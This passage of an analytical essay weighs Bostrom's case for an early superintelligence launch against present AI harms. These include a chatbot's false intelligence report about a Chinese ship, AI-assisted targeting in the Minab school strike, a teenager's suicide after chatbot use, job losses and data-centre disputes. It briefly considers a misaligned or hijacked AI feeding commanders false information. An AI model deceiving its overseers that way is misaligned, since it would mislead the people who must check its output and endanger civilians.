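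Bostrom agrees that a much later launch would be favoured by the view that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, while the young have not, but he rejects that view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable after 70 because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

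Bostrom acknowledges that an old person may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but a young person may want an earlier one to save a parent, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. They might not, because a grandparent who dies at 85 has lost less than a child who dies at five, and many people would give up some of their remaining years to avoid even a small risk to the child.

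### What if nobody lives for 1,400 years?

None of AI's medical results so far shows that it can stop ageing. Bostrom's claim is about a far more capable system, so these results don't refute it, but they give little reason to be confident in it.

The basic rule is oddly insensitive to this doubt. Suppose a successful launch has a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 99 percent chance of leaving life expectancy at 40. Average life expectancy after success is then 53.6 years, and the rule still permits a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. As in Pascal's wager, a small chance of an enormous benefit outweighs nearly everything else. With the same odds and a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk falls below 1 percent. Someone who discounts the future therefore needs substantial confidence in radical life extension before Bostrom's argument can justify a large risk, unless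 superintelligence would also make life much better.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people could be sure the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for the launch of superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face over ten years. That would leave decades for safety research. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. So optimists who expect today's kind of AI to transform medicine have a reason to be more patient about superintelligence.

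The number of deaths a delay causes is also easy to overstate. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is responsible only for the deaths that an earlier superintelligence would have prevented, not for all of the roughly 7 million that will occur during those weeks. If superintelligence arrived two to three days later, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate, and would have saved everyone at once, the delay would cause at most about 510,000 deaths. It would still save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000. The true number of deaths is probably lower, because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

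### People who are not yet born

The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views depends partly on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two answers. On an "equivalence" view, which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a "further-loss" view, it is also bad because of everything that would never happen afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent.

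Bostrom's earlier work stressed the further loss. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lowered the risk of extinction. A ten-year delay is tiny compared with the millions of years humanity might survive, so a small gain in safety can outweigh it.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how its results change if people care only moderately about future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model recommends waiting eight months and gives people an average of 1,120 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of everyone who comes later, the recommended wait rises to 11 years, leaving them 1,008. In the table these figures come from, every case that had called for an immediate launch now called for a wait of at least four years. This seems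 to be one of the strongest objections to the paper, because it doesn't require anyone to value unborn people as much as the living.

How much people care about future generations is disputed. Bostrom argues that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant ones and often leave debts to their successors. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. But caring less about future people is different from not caring at all, and many people would consider it terrible if humanity ended peacefully because nobody could have children.

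### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic concluded from this that the simple rule treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as definitely killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who wants humanity to continue has reason to consider the first worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

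Bostrom replied that the rule identifies only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal outcomes.

His point about the rule is fair, and the paper goes on to consider other factors. His argument about the distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing. A company that launches a system after estimating a 20 percent chance that it will kill everyone is doing something to other people, not just letting technology advance.

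The rule also treats death as the worst result. Some readers objected that a launch could leave people alive in permanent servitude, perhaps to whoever controlled the AI. If such lives were worse than death, the acceptable risk would fall. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

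### One operation on eight billion patients

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks an ordinary person would be astonished by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. He also accuses Bostrom of making a reckless course look attractive while leaving himself room to deny recommending it, and he dreads what policymakers might do with the paper.

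People's first reaction to such an offer may not be their considered view, since many accept a risk greater than 1 percent when they agree to major surgery. But those patients are usually ill and choose for themselves, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including billions of healthy people.

The person-affecting view doesn't require anyone to ignore this, because it specifies whose interests count but doesn't imply that gains to one person can make up for losses to another. Torres describes contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, according to which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A healthy 20-year-old could reasonably reject a principle that let others gamble with her life mainly to extend the lives of people much closer to death. An 85-year-old would also have a complaint against an endless delay,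 though a weaker one if nobody has shown that the treatment works.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more complex ethical view and is worth working out separately. In his analogy, the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the odds can inform whoever makes it. He thinks the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a simple argument for acceleration, he agreed that this was plausible.

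Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but he set that work aside and says he might never finish it.

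## People already harmed by AI and the costs they did not choose

In Bostrom's model, everybody faces the same risk of dying and can hope for the same cure, but the harm AI has done so far has fallen on particular people, many of whom had nothing to gain from it. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic argues that AI is already dangerous because people are forcing an error-prone technology into almost every part of life. He doesn't dismiss fears of rogue agents or superintelligence, but even a system that isn't clever can get people killed if somebody with weapons trusts it too much.

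In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan is more concerned with who gets hurt. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas today's harms fall mostly on people with little power, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan adds that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these people. That claim needs its own evidence, because the harms could be real even if the fear of extinction did not distract from them.

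### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

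CNN revealed the episode in September. Four of its anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed troops were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were in the air, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked into the analyst's report and found that a chatbot had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

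The sources support only the claim that American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report. One source said the report had "almost started a war", which The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changes to "World War III". China might have only protested. But even a 1 percent chance of a war that killed a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and a war between two nuclear powers could kill far more, though RAND's team thought some people would survive one.

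The chatbot's mistake was a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. An officer who read the claim in a chat window might have doubted it, because hallucinations are common. But the standard format made it look like the work of trained analysts, which military officials are used to trusting. Marcetic, citing CNN, also blames younger analysts' excessive trust in AI and the Pentagon's push to adopt it quickly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy calls for putting leading models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff, yet intelligence experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking the models' output.

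The check that finally worked was simply to ask where the report came from, which required no advanced technology. If the report had been labeled as written with a chatbot's help, officials would probably have asked before any aircraft took off.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Bloomberg later counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though its initial investigation reportedly found that American forces were probably to blame.

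The most detailed account of AI's part in the strike is Bloomberg's investigation, which is based on anonymous interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials and summarized in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

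The outdated record then entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers choose targets. Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. Some officers expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they thought so. Palantir says finding such flaws is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

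Bloomberg therefore establishes that people made the original error, that Maven helped pass it along quickly, and that some officers relied on the software for a check it did not provide. It does not show that Maven introduced the error or that a slower process without AI would have caught it, since the record had been wrong for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack a school. NDTV goes too far when it writes that overreliance on AI "was behind" the tragedy, and so does Marcetic when he cites Minab as an example of AI being "directly responsible" for mass death.

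Some earlier accounts put almost no blame on AI. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a close comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, would have revealed the school. These accounts explain where the wrong record came from, and Bloomberg's later reporting helps explain why nobody corrected it, so both can be right.

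Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. That is a good reason not to let the software identify targets alone, but it explains little about Minab, where the military already had the coordinates and was wrong about what stood there. Military Times also reports that Anthropic's Claude, which is built into Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, while Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. Neither source connects Claude to the choice of this school.

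### Why human review failed

People reviewed the target at several stages and approved the strike, so a rule that a human must approve every strike would not have saved the school. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing an error. If they check independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they all consult the same faulty database, they may all miss it as often as one reviewer would, which is once in five.

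Speed made the problem worse. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials had only days to assess them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If one target record in a thousand were as outdated as the one for Minab, the military would have struck 13 such sites. Software that makes each decision slightly more accurate can still increase civilian deaths if it lets commanders attack many more places.

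Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by about 90 percent. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed Minab. Such a review was not required, but it could have brought in someone with a reason to doubt the database. The cuts were a decision about staffing and money, and the military could have kept the team while using the same software.

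A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States launched "indiscriminate attacks", including the one on the school, according to Jeyaretnam (2026) in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* reports that the mission also concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. If the mission is right, the use of software does not excuse the people who gave the orders.

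Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the intelligence behind a target, which supports Albergotti's point that AI could help prevent such mistakes. The public has not been able to compare Bloomberg's findings with the Pentagon's. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the elections at the earliest, and that bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

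Some deaths in war involve AI that does what its users want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites a 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's army used a system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, the army used another system to track these people to their family homes and bombed them there. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's account is correct, more accurate systems would not have protected the families, because the army had accepted their deaths when it chose where to strike.

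### A death after months with a chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that they had negligently released a defective product to children, and that the chatbot drew her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide.

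The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families, on terms they did not publish. The settlement does not prove that the chatbot caused Sewell's death, because companies settle for many reasons and no jury decided the question.

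Causation is hard to establish in such cases. When more than a billion people use AI, some of those who die by suicide will have talked to a chatbot shortly before, even if chatbots have no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with clear signs of possible suicidal planning. The conversations may have helped some of them and harmed others, and the total does not show which was more common. Records of what a chatbot told one person over many months are better evidence about that person's death than any overall figure, although they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

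Unlike the children in Minab, the boy chose to use the service, but a 14-year-old's choice counts for much less than an adult's. The company knew far more than he or his mother did about how the product held people's attention. The model he used was weaker than those of 2026, but it only had to be available at any hour and convincing enough for a lonely teenager to confide in.

### Young people looking for work

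The economic costs of AI are slower and harder to measure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap would be the same if employment in exposed jobs stayed level while employment among the peers grew by 23 percent, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed workers lost their jobs. The economists do not claim that AI is destroying work in general, and the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement".

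France's central bank found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. That fits the American result if companies keep existing staff and stop recruiting beginners. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI barely affects. A weak economy might explain much of such a fall, particularly since interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

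Together, these studies make it plausible that AI is making it harder for young people to start certain careers, but they do not show that it is causing mass unemployment. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. But a count of layoffs leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

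A graduate who never gets a first job receives no redundancy pay and may not know that AI played a part. The employer saves a salary, customers may pay lower prices, and older workers may gain if AI makes them more productive. The graduate's loss could last, because beginners in many professions learn by doing the simple tasks that companies now give to software.

### Call-centre workers abroad

Call centres employ many people in middle-income countries, where the work often pays better than the alternatives. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had grown for more than ten years, peaked in December 2023, and since fallen by 5.3 percent. The fall started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two are linked.

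Comparing current employment with its peak may understate the decline, because employment had been growing. If it would otherwise have kept growing by 3 percent a year, it is now about 13 percent lower than it would have been. But the Philippine industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Work may be moving to the Philippines from more expensive countries even as total employment shrinks. If so, Filipino workers have gained from the same pressure to cut costs that could later threaten their jobs.

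In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices. They usually earned less, which is a loss, though much better than long unemployment. A worker in Manila also has no vote in the countries whose companies buy the software, and a tax on AI profits in the United States would not normally pay for retraining in the Philippines.

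### Towns that could vote

People who live near planned data centres have had more say. By CNBC's count, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes are good evidence of how people in those towns felt, but they don't measure the damage, and towns where people were already angry were probably more likely to hold a vote.

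Data centres also bring jobs and, in some places, tax revenue. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to them has added 319,000 jobs above trend. A town may still refuse a data centre if most of the jobs end when construction does while the noise and higher bills continue. Its refusal may push the project to a place with less power to resist. O'Sullivan points to Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis. He writes that Elon Musk's AI company releases between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde into the air there.

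### Who gains and who pays

| People harmed | Who gains | Who chose | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in Minab | Commanders who want speed; Palantir | American officials | No public admission of responsibility |
| Crew of the Chinese ship, put at risk | Analysts who save time | An analyst and senior officers | None needed, since nobody boarded |
| Sewell Setzer and his family | Character.AI and its investors | The company, and a child using its product | A settlement on secret terms |
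| Young people seeking a first job | Employers, customers, some older staff | Employers | Mostly none |
| Call-centre workers in middle-income countries | Companies that cut costs, and their customers | Mostly foreign companies | Other work for many, usually at lower pay |
| Neighbours of data centres | AI companies and users, landowners, builders | Companies and officials, or voters where there was a ballot | Some tax revenue and jobs |

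People can willingly accept a loss if they share in the gain, and technologies that raise total income make it possible to compensate those who lose. In most of these cases, nobody has arranged compensation. A company that saves $10 million by closing a call centre could give 500 workers $10,000 each and keep half, but the market does not require it to, and in many countries neither does the law. Some losses cannot be compensated at all. In a statement to the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said Minab showed that "civilians with no power in the decisions that led to conflict" suffer the most.

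An early launch of superintelligence would also impose unequal risks on old and young people, but Bostrom argues that both could expect to live longer as a result. People who are bombed gain nothing from faster target selection.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

The Nation argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about the harm done by AI that obeys its users. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance so that they could not change their hypotheses to fit the results.

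Hoes and Gilardi had participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how worried the participants were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

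This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger drives out fear of another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of heavy news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about everything without having to choose, but a newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings has to take a day from one subject to give it to another.

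Events since then fit the experiments fairly well. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 percent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet eight weeks after Coxon's extinction warning spread worldwide, voters were rejecting data centres over water and electricity bills. Lichtenberg suspected that anger about data centres had helped Coxon find an audience, which would mean that concern about a present harm increased attention to a distant one.

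### Money and laws

The experiments can't show whether fear of extinction diverts money and lawmaking. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, argue that it does, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously. Their evidence includes the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded that placed somebody in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

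The figures show that people worried about extinction have money and access. Showing a diversion would also require knowing what the money would otherwise have paid for. A donor who funds alignment research because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to malaria nets, or to nothing, rather than to lawyers for people harmed by algorithms. The sum is also tiny compared with the $840 billion that companies in the United States now spend on data centres each year. The fellowship is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would have done differently without it. The Senate's forums also covered jobs, elections and privacy.

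O'Sullivan's claim about careers is more plausible. He writes that young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose to work on superintelligence instead of present harms. This is a real trade-off because a person can work on only one project at a time, but he doesn't say how many have switched.

O'Sullivan also argues that lawmakers concentrate on speculative systems. His examples are President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its heaviest duties on very large models, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and a section of the European Union's AI Act. These examples support his argument unevenly. Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, so it no longer diverts attention from present harms. The British body, now the AI Security Institute, tests whether existing models can break into networks, a danger that stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. The European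 act also tries to regulate present harms, as O'Sullivan concedes, so it counts against the view that attention to speculative harms must crowd out attention to present ones.

Müller and Spielkamp have a better objection, which resembles the comparison with Pascal's wager. If trillions of possible future people count, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any present harm. They add that forecasters tend to favour simple routes to disaster, such as a misaligned machine, over long ones. On a longer route, human rights abuses might weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate when a global danger arrives. The point is fair, though they acknowledge that showing how common the bias is would take more research.

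### Dangers and remedies in common

Poor people would also die in a global catastrophe, so concern for them is no reason to ignore one. In a disaster that killed many people but not everyone, they would probably die at higher rates, because they have fewer doctors and less money to leave, and usually wait longer for vaccines. Calling extinction a worry of the rich therefore misstates who is at risk, even if rich people talk about it most. But this argument doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget, or address O'Sullivan's complaint that the companies doing the harm have too much influence over which dangers people discuss.

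Writers on the left disagree about this. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips warns against dismissing the larger dangers as hype and calls for confronting them through organised labour and state regulation together. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, argues that managing both job losses and security dangers will require challenging the concentrated power of the AI industry.

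Some remedies would serve both concerns. If companies were liable for what their products do, they would have a reason to protect teenagers and to contain their agents. Independent investigators with full access could examine a strike on a school or a break-in at another company. Militaries could also require reports to state which parts came from AI and require someone to check the original source. That rule would have helped with the Chinese ship, and it would make it harder for a misaligned or hijacked system to feed commanders false information.

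Other remedies address only one concern. Paying call-centre workers for lost wages would not prevent a pandemic, and a treaty limiting the largest training runs would not have helped Megan Garcia's son, because the chatbot he used was already on the market. A general slowdown would give young workers more time to adapt and safety researchers more time to work, but if optimists are right about medicine, people who are already ill would wait longer for treatments.
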